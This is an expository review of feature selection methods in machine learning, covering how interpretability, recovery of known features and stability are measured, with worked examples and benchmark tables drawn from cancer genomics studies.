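Muñoz Romero, Gorostiaga and colleagues (2020), who developed IVI, argue in *Informative variable identifier* that discovering relationships among features makes a selection more interpretable and gives people more confidence in it. Bote-Curiel, Ruiz-Llorente and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate feature selection and autoencoder embeddings of ovarian cancer*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since some methods only pick out relevant features while others also show how the features are related.

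IVI trains a linear classifier on many resamples of the data and studies how the weights vary:

1. Mark a feature as relevant if the confidence interval of its weight excludes zero.
2. Link two features as redundant if their weights are strongly correlated across the resamples, whether positively or negatively.
3. Keep every feature in a linked group that contains at least one relevant feature, and label the rest as noise.
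4. Rank the kept features by the size of their average weight divided by the squared width of its confidence interval.

In the five-feature example, IVI would report that C and D are informative and redundant with each other. SVEA gives them equal scores, which doesn't show that one could replace the other. But IVI would label A and B as noise because their average weights would be zero. It finds redundancies between features but cannot show that two features work only as a pair.

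Bote-Curiel and colleagues applied a modified version of IVI to clinical data from 54 patients with ovarian cancer. The label recorded whether the cancer progressed within six months of the last platinum chemotherapy. IVI linked seven features that all reflect whether the patient had chemotherapy before surgery, which helps avoid treating them as seven separate findings.

However, the informative features also included progression-free survival, the time from the first chemotherapy to progression. This feature nearly restates the label, and doctors wouldn't know its value when they needed a prediction. IVI selected it even though the method shows the relationships among features.

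### Axioms for the selected set

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, study methods that explain a model by selecting a set of features. Many of these look for the set with the highest value, subject to a limit or penalty on its size. Such methods have three properties that resemble Shapley's axioms:

- Symmetry: if two features contribute equally to every set, and a best set contains only one of them, swapping in the other gives another best set.
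- Dummy: if a feature contributes nothing to any set, at least one best set leaves it out.
- Marginalism: if every feature's contributions are the same in two games, the best sets are also the same.

These properties apply to the selected set, but Covert and colleagues note that more than one method can satisfy them. Suppose the value of a set in the five-feature example is its best possible accuracy minus a penalty of λ per feature. {A, B} is worth 1 − 2λ, C or D alone is worth 0.8 − λ, and the empty set is worth 0.5. The best selection is {A, B} if λ is below 0.2, C or D if λ is between 0.2 and 0.3, and the empty set if λ is above 0.3. All of these selections are consistent with the axioms.

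Covert and colleagues also warn that a selection may include only one of several correlated features, which can mislead users. Someone who sees only C in the list might conclude that D has nothing to do with the disease.

Axioms for importance scores can contradict each other. Under the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, C must score zero because it adds nothing once A and B are known. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) requires a non-zero score for any feature associated with the label, so C must score above zero. This requirement is meant to avoid dismissing features that prediction doesn't need but that may belong to the true causal model.

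Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate the choice with the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area, which provide overlapping information. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds would rate both lower because of the overlap, while someone looking for useful predictors might not.

### Conditions on the process and on the result

The table compares the conditions on the process with five conditions on the result. The last column shows how C and D, the features SVEA selects in the five-feature example, do on each test.

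| Condition | Test | Sense of "matters" | Do C and D pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent process | Can an outsider recalculate the scores and see how interactions count? | none by itself | yes |
| Relation to the task | Does the calculation use the labels or the final classifier? | information or use by the classifier, depending on the reading | yes |
| Meaningful scores | Can one say what a score of 0.2 means without using the word "importance"? | depends on what the score measures | yes, a share of training error |
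| Sufficiency | Can a classifier predict as well from the selected features as from all of them? | information about the label | no, 80% against 100% |
| Recovery | If the true rule is known, does the selection match the features in it? | information, or cause if the rule is causal | no, neither is in the rule |
| Stability | Does a new sample lead to the same selection? | none by itself | yes, in large samples |
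| Fit with domain knowledge | Would an expert have expected these features? | often cause | probably, since C is a lab test |
| Use by people | Does the selection help people with a task, such as predicting the classifier's output? | use by the classifier | yes, if the classifier repeats C |

Sufficiency has a stricter form that applies to one case at a time. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines it as finding a minimal set S whose values give the same label probabilities as all the values together:

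P(Y | x_S) = P(Y | x).

The probabilities can come from the data, to find which features carry information about the label, or from a trained model, to find which features the model uses. The selected features may differ. For a patient with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, both A and B are needed when using the data's probabilities, but C is enough when using those of a classifier that repeats C.

*A Transparent and Nonlinear Method for Variable Selection* measures recovery by the share of selected features that are relevant. This is not enough by itself, because a selection containing only A would score 100% even though A is useless without B. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability* (2024) applies a broader standard. It criticises one method for missing features that are informative only in combination, and another for not consistently choosing the smaller of two redundant sets.

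Stability is more a check on the other conditions than a goal of its own, because a method that always picked the first two columns of the dataset would be perfectly stable without showing which features matter. Instability is still a reason to doubt the selected features. Bote-Curiel and colleagues found that IVI could return different features each time they ran it on the same small dataset, so they ran it many times and suggest keeping the features that appear in 90% of the runs.

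Fit with domain knowledge is easy to check informally, and some researchers measure it for gene lists using standard terms for gene function. But this criterion favours features that experts already know, and an expected feature can still be a poor choice. For example, an oncologist would expect time until progression to be related to progression-free survival, but the two measure nearly the same thing.

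Only the test of use by people involves a reader, so it comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "interpretable". But a classifier can pass it even if its users learn little about the disease. For example, if the classifier repeats C, anyone who knows this can predict all its outputs without having heard of the two genetic variants.

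## Which methods find the features known to matter

In the five-feature example, the label is the XOR of A and B. C matches the label 80% of the time, D copies C, and E is noise. The table shows which features each method keeps in a large sample.

| Method | Keeps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, top two | C, D | it scores each feature alone, so A and B get zero |
| ReliefF, a few neighbours | A, B | it compares cases that match on the other features |
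| ReliefF, all cases as neighbours | C, D | it no longer holds the other features constant |
| RFECV with a linear SVM | C or D | a weighted sum cannot express "A and B differ" |
| RFECV with a full decision tree | A, B, C | it drops A or B before C, so it never tries A and B alone |
| Lasso | C, D or both | it is linear and has no preference between copies |
| Elastic net | C, D | it is linear and splits the weight equally |
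| Best small tree | A, B | it searches combinations of splits |
| SVEA | C, D | it divides the error of a linear classifier |
| Shapley values of the best possible accuracy | A, B, C, D | all four tie |
| SHAP, for a classifier that has learned the rule | A, B | the classifier ignores the other features |
| INTERACT | A, B | the labels stay consistent without C and D |
| Knockoffs with a forest, q = 20% | nothing | the method needs at least five selections |

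One example isn't enough to rank the methods. A and B form a pure interaction, which is the hardest kind of signal for most methods to detect. If every relevant feature had a clear main effect and no copies, almost all of these methods would find the right features.

### How simulations measure recovery

In larger simulations, too, the researchers choose which features determine the label. *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013) uses precision and recall, which the F1 score combines. Precision is the share of selected features that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that the method selects. For a method that returns a ranking, researchers often count how many of the p relevant features appear in the top p.

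Precision and recall depend on which features count as correct. A method that selects C and D scores zero on both if only A and B count, but has 100% precision and 50% recall if all four relevant features count. *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection* uses simulated data with informative features, linear and nonlinear combinations of them, and noise. It does not specify which redundant features are best and requires only that a valid selection exclude the noise.

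Simulations leave out some of the difficulties of real data. Trotskii, Farea and Emmert-Streib (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-based Feature Selection*, point out that real measurements contain errors and that a dataset may lack some relevant features. On real data, however, nobody knows which features truly matter, so researchers usually judge the results by how well they predict. Gao and Sun, for example, compare lists of interactions with the known pairs in simulations, but judge lists from real data by the prediction error of a model that uses them.

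Mistakes can also come from the trained model rather than the method that explains it. For example, the model may contain interactions that are not in the true rule that generated the data. Oh therefore runs each simulation twice, applying the explanation methods first to the true rule and then to models trained on noisy data from that rule.

### Curved effects and pure interactions

Early benchmarks showed that whether a method finds the relevant features depends on the kind of signal. *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* includes an XOR problem with 300 cases, two relevant features and 98 irrelevant ones. BAHSIC, which starts with all the features and removes them, found exactly the right two. FOHSIC, which uses the same measure of dependence but adds features one at a time, found neither. In simulated survey data, *Performance comparison of linear and non-linear feature selection methods*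 (2019) reports an average F1 score of 0.83 for nonlinear methods and 0.26 for linear ones. More data helped the linear methods, but they still scored lower than the nonlinear ones. The F1 score for ordinary least squares rose from 0.09 with 200 cases to 0.58 with 5,000, using discrete variables and the lower of two noise levels.

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on nonlinear problems with 1,000 cases each. In the "ring" problem, a case is positive if its values on two features place it on a ring. The XOR problem is like the one with A and B, but with continuous features. Two more problems combine these signals, and one of them adds a pair of features whose sum matters. The researchers added noise features to the relevant ones until there were 2,048 features in total.

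The table gives the share of relevant features that each method ranked in the top p, averaged over all dataset sizes. The last row is calculated, and it is well above zero because the smallest datasets contain little or no noise.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% |
| SHAP for the forest | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% |
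| mRMR | 100% | 13% | 82% | 75% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| Relief | 40% | 73% | 37% | 44% |
| Shapley values for a neural network | 24% | 52% | 35% | 55% |
| Random order | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |

mRMR is a filter that looks for features with high mutual information with the label and little overlap with each other. LassoNet is a neural network with a penalty that removes features. Both have a clear strength and a clear weakness, and they are opposites.

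The ring is easy for mRMR and forests because each of its features is informative by itself. A vertical line near the left edge runs along the ring for much of its length, while one through the centre crosses it only briefly, so the probability of a positive label varies with the first feature alone. Neither XOR feature is informative by itself, so a greedy tree's splitting criterion doesn't favour either of them for the first split.

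When a dataset contained several kinds of signal, methods tended to find the features that were easiest for them to detect. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that features with additive effects can keep methods from finding those that matter only in combination, unless there are many cases per feature. They also caution that their neural networks may have been poorly fitted in some settings, which may partly explain the low scores.

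In a fifth dataset, seven features caused the label and many others were only correlated with it. No method was good at telling the causes from the correlated features. The best, SHAP applied to the forest, placed only 29% of the causes in its top seven.

Correlation between features also changes how methods rank on purely linear problems. In *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses*, Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues (2026) simulated data with numerical outcomes and far more features than cases. When the features were uncorrelated, the lasso was among the three best methods on both F1 score and the share of false selections. When they were correlated, the lasso was no longer among the three methods with the lowest share of false selections, while SuSiE, a Bayesian method designed for features that can substitute for each other, entered that group. The lasso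 still had a slightly better F1 score than SuSiE, and no method was best in every setting.

### Seventeen methods on real data

In *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) compared predictions more broadly, on 23 real classification datasets with between 9 and 20,000 features, including the leukaemia data on which Guyon and colleagues tested RFE. They were mainly interested in the conditional inference forest (CIF), which chooses features by a statistical test, as did the forest that reduced bias in Strobl and colleagues' simulations.

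For each dataset, they ranked the features using four fifths of the cases. They then trained logistic regression, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the top 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 features, where the dataset had that many. They tested each classifier on the remaining fifth of the cases and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class.

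The table gives each method's average rank on the 22 datasets in the main comparison. The last column gives balanced accuracy on the 14 datasets with complete results, where Milletich and colleagues chose each method's settings without using the dataset being tested.

| Method | Family | Average rank | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | embedded | 5.17 | 81.6% |
| XGBoost | embedded | 5.58 | 80.9% |
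| CatBoost | embedded | 5.85 | 80.5% |
| CIF | embedded | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| Random forest | embedded | 6.27 | 80.2% |
| RFE with a random forest | wrapper | 6.98 | 79.5% |
| ExtraTrees | embedded | 7.45 | 78.9% |
| Decision tree | embedded | 7.67 | 77.4% |
| Randomised tree | embedded | 10.05 | 75.2% |
| Conditional inference tree | embedded | 10.34 | 75.7% |
| Boruta | wrapper | 10.51 | 74.7% |
| Multiple-correlation filter | filter | 10.65 | 73.4% |
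| Permutation importance | wrapper | 10.76 | 68.9% |
| cforest | embedded | 11.36 | 68.7% |
| Randomised-dependence filter | filter | 12.29 | 70.7% |
| ctree | embedded | 12.86 | 68.9% |
| Conditional permutation importance | wrapper | 13.13 | 59.8% |

The three best methods build their trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. But only about two percentage points separate the top six methods, so the choice among them matters little. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) did slightly worse than ranking features by their importance in a single forest, although it takes more computation.

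Boruta's low position may be due more to the test than to Boruta. The method is designed to decide which features are relevant at all, so many can tie for first place, and a top-five list has to break the ties by some other rule.

The comparison also has gaps, even with 17 methods. It leaves out ReliefF, the lasso and SHAP. Both filters score features one at a time, and all four wrappers rely on random forests.

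On the 15 datasets with more than 100 features, using only CIF's top 100 instead of all the features raised balanced accuracy by 5.8 percentage points for the SVM and 7.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but lowered it by 2.2 for logistic regression. Trotskii and colleagues compared 14 methods on four datasets and also found that selection doesn't always help. No method was best on all four datasets.

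### Where forests overlook informative features

Milletich and colleagues also tested how well the methods recover informative features from eight simulated datasets, with complications such as redundant features, strong correlations, weak signals and noise features with 500 categories. None of the datasets isolates a pure interaction. On average, 34% of the features in CIF's lists were informative, ranking it eighth of 17 methods. The maximum possible was about 50%, because the lists contain up to 100 features and the datasets have at most ten informative ones. CIF ranked an informative feature first 64% of the time, placing it twelfth. It came fourth for prediction, so a method that ranks features well for prediction is not necessarily the best at finding the informative ones.

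In the dataset with redundant features, 83% of the features CIF selected were either informative or redundant with an informative feature. Random selection would already average 60%, because 30 of the 50 features were of these two kinds.

Forests have a further problem when there are many features, because they usually consider only a random sample of them at each split. With 1,000 features, a common default is to consider 32. If only two features are informative, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 6%. Milletich and colleagues simulated 250 cases with two informative features among 1,000. Only 9% of CIF's splits used an informative feature, compared with 100% when CIF could consider every feature at every split.

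The informative features can still rank highest, because the other splits are spread over hundreds of noise features. In the ring problem, random forests ranked the two relevant features highest even among 2,048 features. Pure interactions are harder for forests, as the earlier benchmark with 1,000 features showed. Milletich and colleagues recommend checking how often the splits use the top-ranked features and, if possible, running a small forest that considers all the features.

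### Why accurate predictions don't prove recovery

In Mori and colleagues' simulations, stronger correlations made the true features harder to find but had little effect on prediction. A single good substitute for the true features can do the same. In the five-feature example, if lab test C were right 99% of the time, a classifier could reach 99% accuracy using C alone, even though C is not part of the rule.

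The right features can also score only slightly higher than others. Suppose Milletich and colleagues had applied their test to the five-feature example, keeping two features. With A and B, the SVM and the nearest-neighbour classifier would be perfect but logistic regression would be at chance, so the three would average 83% accuracy. With C and D, the average would be at most 80%, so finding the true rule could gain only about three percentage points.

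The number of features a method selects also doesn't show whether it found the right ones. Madelon, an artificial dataset, has 500 features, of which five determine the label, 15 are combinations of those five, and the rest are noise. Madakkatel and Hyppönen report that their own method kept 21 features, powershap kept 10, and BorutaShap, which combines Boruta with SHAP, kept six. Five features are enough for prediction and 20 are relevant in total, so a short or a long selection could be right, depending on the goal, but the counts don't show how many of the selected features are noise.

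### Explanations as feature selectors

Some researchers test an explanation by training a new model on its most important features. Rayegan and Menzies (2025), in *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*, did this on 60 datasets, mostly about configuring software or planning projects. Their method, EZR, labels a few carefully chosen cases and builds a short decision tree from them. They counted the features EZR selected, then took the same number from each of ReliefF, SHAP and ANOVA (a filter that compares group averages).

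They trained LightGBM on each selection to predict how good a configuration would be. The score is 100 if the model's recommendation is the best configuration in the dataset and 0 if it is as good as the median. The table averages their published scores over the 19 datasets with at least 20 features.

| Features | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 93 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 90 |
| Chosen by EZR | 88 |
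| Chosen by ReliefF | 86 |
| Chosen by ANOVA | 85 |

EZR used at most 150 labelled cases to choose its features, while the other methods had all the labels, so its result is better than its rank suggests. Rayegan and Menzies found that the methods reached 75% of the best score about equally often, but SHAP reached 90% more often than the others on datasets with many features. On 53 of the 60 datasets, no selection beat using all the features, and some scored much lower. On one dataset with 16 features, the four selections of seven features scored between 59 and 74, compared with 99 for the full set.

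This is a fair test of whether an explanation identifies useful predictors. But nobody knows the true features in these datasets, so the results can't show which method recovers them best.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the whole explanation instead of only its top features. For SHAP, they average each feature's scores over cases with similar values of that feature, which gives one curve per feature. They then add up the curves to predict the model's output for new cases. The only further training sets the overall level, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation itself.

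One study compared SHAP with partial dependence, which sets a feature to each of its values in turn and averages the model's predictions. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best additive summary of the model. In the study's tests, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on independent features but better on real data, where features depend on each other.

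An explanation can fail this test and still identify the right features. For a classifier that computes the XOR of A and B, A's SHAP score is 0.25 for half of the patients with A = 1 and −0.25 for the other half. These scores average to zero, so A's curve is flat, as is B's, and the rebuilt predictor outputs 0.5 for every patient. Yet ranking features by average absolute SHAP score puts A and B first.

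### Which family suits which signal

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier benchmarks of Relief methods and the results on the lasso.

| Signal | Best choice | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of nearly independent features | the lasso, though many other methods also work | firm, because theory and simulations agree |
| Curved effects of single features | forests or mutual information | fairly firm, because the reason is clear, but from few benchmarks |
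| Pairs with no main effects | Relief methods with near neighbours | firm in simulations with up to a few thousand features |
| Interactions of four or more features | no reliable method | fairly firm, except in clean data with few features |
| Features with close substitutes | depends on whether the goal is a short or a full list | firm that recovery gets worse, weak on which method is best |
| Unknown signals in real data, judged by prediction | boosted trees and forests | fairly firm against simple filters, weak among the top six methods |

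The greatest uncertainty is how often each kind of signal occurs in real data. Passemiers and colleagues expect features in real problems to be individually informative more often than in their simulations, which would favour forests and simple filters. The choice of datasets and competing methods can also bias a comparison. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in a meta-analysis of research on filters.

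Someone who doesn't know what kind of signal to expect can run two methods with different weaknesses. If ReliefF ranks a feature near the top and mutual information ranks it near the bottom, the feature may matter mainly through its interaction with another feature, and searching for that other feature is a sensible next step.

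## Whether the same features are selected again

The true features are unknown in real data, but researchers can repeat the selection on a different sample and check whether they get the same features. If two hospitals with similar patients each select ten genes and the lists have almost none in common, neither list explains the disease well, because a reader can't tell which genes were selected because of the disease and which because of the particular patients sampled.

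Breast cancer researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted survival. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) note in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that a list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common.

### Measuring stability

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 stability measures in the literature, none of which had all five properties they wanted. Their own measure uses the results of M runs of a selection method, usually on bootstrap samples, which draw cases from the original data with replacement. If p_f is the share of runs that select feature f, the variance of its selection is

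s_f² = [M/(M − 1)] p_f (1 − p_f).

This is zero if every run selects the feature or none does. With d features, of which a run selects k̄ on average, the stability is

Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ s_f²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)].

The denominator is the average variance expected if each run picked the same number of features at random. Φ is therefore 1 when every run selects the same features and 0 on average when the selection is random.

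Suppose three runs on the five-feature example select {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. A, D and E have a variance of 0 because every run selects A and no run selects D or E. B and C each have a variance of 1/3, so the average over the five features is 0.133. Each run selects two features of five, so the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and Φ is 1 − 0.133/0.24 = 0.44.

When all runs select the same number of features, calculating Φ from the overlaps between runs gives the same result. The three pairs of runs share 2, 1 and 1 features, or 1.33 on average. Two runs that each selected two of the five features at random would share 0.8 on average, so Φ is (1.33 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.8) = 0.44. Without this correction for chance, long lists look stable whatever the method. Random selections of four features out of five share 80% of their features on average, compared with 67% in the three runs above, but their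 expected Φ is zero.

Nogueira and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent. They take this scale from Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, because their formula is equivalent to kappa when each run is treated as a rater.

A low Φ can be harmless. If the lasso keeps lab test C in half of the runs and its copy D in the other half, the predictions are the same every time. But Φ approaches 0.375, which counts as poor, because the formula treats C and D as unrelated. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses stability in such data.

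### Why many lists predict equally well

Ein-Dor and colleagues tested whether the breast cancer lists disagreed only because the groups had studied different patients with different instruments and methods. They applied one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The method ranks genes by their correlation with five-year survival without metastasis and keeps the top 70.

Each 70-gene list came from a different draw of 77 of the 96 patients. Any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With bootstrap samples, which better imitate independent groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

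Genes further down the ranking also predicted well. Ein-Dor and colleagues trained classifiers on the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven of these classifiers did as well as the one based on the top 70, including one that used ranks 701 to 770. They repeated this with 1,000 other training sets, and in more than 70% of them at least one lower-ranked group matched or beat the top 70.

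Ein-Dor and colleagues give three reasons why different samples of patients produce different top genes. Many genes are correlated with survival (1,234 by their count), the correlations are similar in size, and they fluctuate from sample to sample. With 77 patients, the typical fluctuation is about 0.1, while the top genes have correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and fluctuate independently, the weaker one will rank higher in about a third of samples. Ein-Dor and colleagues conclude that the top 70 genes should not be considered the main candidates for cancer drug targets.

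Lists with different genes may still reflect the same biology. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* reports that two lists shared only two genes, but that 142 cancer-related gene sets were over-represented in both. Different lists can also lead to similar predictions for individual patients. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* found 77–81% agreement between two predictors that were entering clinical use.

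The same thing happens with whole models. Babbar and colleagues found hundreds of near-optimal decision trees for some datasets. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 that researchers look at all the models that predict almost equally well and report the range of each feature's importance across them.

In the five-feature example, suppose that C and D were each right 99% of the time instead of 80%. A classifier could then be at least 99% accurate using A and B, only C, or only D. If a difference of one percentage point is too small to matter, each of these four features is essential to one good classifier and unnecessary to another. "The features that matter" could then mean the features that a particular classifier uses, the four that at least one good classifier uses, or those that every good classifier needs, in which case there are none. When C and D are right only 80% of the time,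 the ambiguity largely disappears, because every good classifier needs A and B.

### Stability selection

Repeated runs can also improve the selection itself. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw half of the cases at random.
2. Run a selection method on them, such as the lasso with a range of penalties.
3. Repeat this many times, usually 100.
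4. For each penalty, calculate the share of runs that select each feature.
5. Keep the features whose share reaches a threshold π at one or more of the penalties. The usual threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9.

If there are p features and each run selects q of them on average, counting all penalties together, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / [(2π − 1)p].

With 4,088 genes and a threshold of 0.9, each run could select up to 57 genes and the bound on false selections would stay below one. With a threshold of 0.6, the limit would be 28 genes.

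The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are interchangeable, so that none is more likely to be selected than another. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the second assumption is perhaps stronger than one would like. It fails if some irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones and others are not. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that runs the selection on both halves of each split, and shows that the same bound then holds even with a single split.

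Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin B2 production in bacteria, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that only these six could have a real connection with the outcome. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six unshuffled ones. A version that also varies the penalty on each gene at random found all six before any shuffled gene.

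Nogueira and colleagues compared stability selection with the lasso on four other datasets. Stability selection had a higher average Φ with every setting they tried, although on two datasets some of the differences were not statistically significant.

But repetition can't correct a method that detects the wrong kind of signal. In large samples from the five-feature example, the lasso misses A and B in almost every run, so stability selection with the lasso misses them too. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that success depends on how well the procedure ranks the features.

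Selections can also be split between similar features. If C and D were near-copies and the lasso picked C in half of the runs and D in the rest, neither would reach a threshold of 0.6, and stability selection would discard both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention, as a possible remedy, counting how often the runs select at least one member of a group of related features.

### Thirty-two methods on breast cancer data

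*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared eight selection methods on four breast cancer datasets, where the task was to predict whether the cancer would spread. Four are filters that score one gene at a time: the t-test, the Wilcoxon test, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance. The other four are RFE with an SVM, forward selection, the lasso and the elastic net.

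They ran each method once on its own and with three ways of pooling the rankings from many bootstrap samples, for 32 methods in all. The first averages a gene's ranks. The second, a form of stability selection, counts how often the gene makes the top 100. The third gives credit that falls exponentially with rank.

The table shows the accuracy of 100-gene lists as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient whose cancer spread than to one whose cancer did not, so random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier assigns each patient to the class whose average gene activity is closest to theirs. In the last column, the genes come from a single run on one dataset, and the classifier was trained and tested on the other datasets.

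| Method | Single run | Pooled by stability selection | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Lasso | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Elastic net | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| RFE | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Wilcoxon test | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Random genes | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Forward selection | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Relative entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

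No method was significantly more accurate than picking 100 genes at random, possibly because so many genes are correlated with survival. Ein-Dor and colleagues found this correlation in about 21% of the genes in their data, so a random hundred would include about 21 of them. With shorter lists, random selection fell further behind the other methods.

Haury and colleagues measured stability by counting the genes that two lists shared. They compared lists from overlapping samples of patients, from non-overlapping halves of one dataset, and from different datasets. The filters were clearly more stable than RFE, forward selection, the lasso and the elastic net. Lists from separate halves of one dataset differed about as much as lists from different datasets, so the main cause of instability was the small number of patients rather than differences between the groups studied.

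Pooling helped significantly only for relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance. RFE seemed to benefit only when the samples had patients in common. Stability selection did not make the lasso significantly more stable. The elastic net was no more stable than the lasso, although Zou and Hastie designed it to keep correlated genes together.

Haury and colleagues measured a list's interpretability by how many biological functions were over-represented in it, using the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. The filters did much better than the other methods, although many lists from every method had no over-represented functions. The functions also changed from sample to sample, and among the single-run methods, only the filters produced functions significantly more stable than those of random lists. Different lists may therefore reflect similar biology, but this can't be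 assumed.

Filters aren't always the most stable methods. In *Evaluation of Toxicogenomics Approaches for Assessing the Risk of Nongenotoxic Carcinogenicity*, Eichner, Wrzodek and colleagues (2014) used gene activity in rat livers to predict which chemicals cause cancer without damaging DNA directly. Ranking genes by SVM weights or by RFE gave considerably more stable lists than the t-test, which is a filter. However, each sample contained 90% of the training chemicals, so any two samples overlapped heavily, and Haury and colleagues found that comparisons between overlapping samples can be misleading.

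### Stable lists that barely depend on the label

Relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance gave stable lists with many over-represented functions, but these lists predicted worse than random genes. Haury and colleagues traced the problem to genes with low activity and a few extreme values. Both filters compare a gene's distribution in the two classes. If the extreme values fall mostly in one class, the gene varies much more in that class and gets a very high score. The same genes have extreme values in sample after sample, so the filters keep selecting them almost regardless of the labels.

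Judging the lists only by their stability and gene functions would have favored these two filters and probably led to false conclusions about why breast cancer spreads. Haury and colleagues suggest removing genes that vary little before using such filters. Another check is to shuffle the labels and run the selection again, because a list that hardly changes provides little information about the label.

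*Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (Oka and Takefuji, 2026) has a similar weakness. Oka and Takefuji ranked 1,936 molecular features of breast tumours from 705 patients by their importance for predicting whether the patient was alive at the last follow-up. To test consistency, they deleted each method's top feature and ran the method again, without resampling the patients. They called a method consistent only if the features ranked 2 to 20 all moved up exactly one place.

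The second column of the table gives the number of those 19 features that were still in the top 19 after the deletion, based on the published rankings. The other columns show how well a random forest predicted using each method's top 20 features.

| Method | Features kept, of 19 | Accuracy | Deaths identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 19 | 88.6% | 23% |
| Rank correlation with survival | 19 | 88.0% | 19% |
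| Lasso | 18 | 87.7% | 15% |
| Linear regression | 17 | 88.1% | 20% |
| Random forest | 9 | 88.0% | 20% |
| Principal component analysis | 8 | 87.7% | 11% |
| XGBoost | 4 | 88.1% | 19% |

Only variance and rank correlation met the definition of consistency. Both score each feature separately, so deleting one feature can't change the order of the others. Oka and Takefuji acknowledge that this result is inevitable. Meeting the definition doesn't show that the two methods would select the same features in new patients.

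A method that accounts for combinations of features should sometimes fail this test. In the five-feature example, B is useless once A is gone, so a good method has to replace B with C or D. The test is also all-or-nothing, so the lasso, which kept 18 of the 19 features, gets the same result as XGBoost, which kept four.

Oka and Takefuji favour ranking features by variance, which scored best for both consistency and prediction. But variance ignores the label, and because they did not rescale the features, the ranking depends partly on the units of measurement. Its predictions are also only slightly more accurate than always predicting "alive", which would be right for the 86.7% of patients who were alive. Their main point, that accurate prediction does not guarantee stable importance scores, is sound, but the resampling by Ein-Dor and colleagues is better evidence for it.

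### When a shorter list is less stable

Shortening a list of selected features should make it easier to read but can make it less stable. Suppose 20 genes out of 1,000 are equally good predictors. If a method keeps only five of them, it picks them by chance, and two runs will share 1.25 genes on average, which gives a Φ of about 0.25. If the method keeps all 20, every run gives the same list and Φ is 1.

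Loeffler-Wirth, Kreuz and colleagues (2022), in *Classifying Germinal Center Derived Lymphomas*, argue that stability matters in gene lists for telling types of lymphoma apart, because it makes the genes easier to interpret biologically. They say researchers undervalue stability when they look for the smallest list that classifies accurately and treat longer lists as overfitted, as they often do. In data from 873 lymphomas, they grouped genes that were active together into modules. The modules classified the tumours about as well as much shorter published lists, and so did random subsets with a fifth of a module's genes.

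These modules contain between 129 and 1,154 genes, too many to consider one by one, so a reader would have to interpret a module by its function, such as cell division.

A simulation by Nogueira and colleagues also shows the advantage of keeping related features together. Half of the 100 features were relevant and strongly correlated with each other. When they tuned the elastic net only for prediction, Φ was 0.34. A different penalty raised Φ to 0.98, while the error stayed at 14%. With that penalty, all runs selected the 50 relevant features and rarely selected an irrelevant one.

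Considering stability when choosing the lasso's penalty reduced the number of irrelevant features in the final selection from 12 to zero. But the lasso still missed 39 of the 50 relevant features, up from 38.

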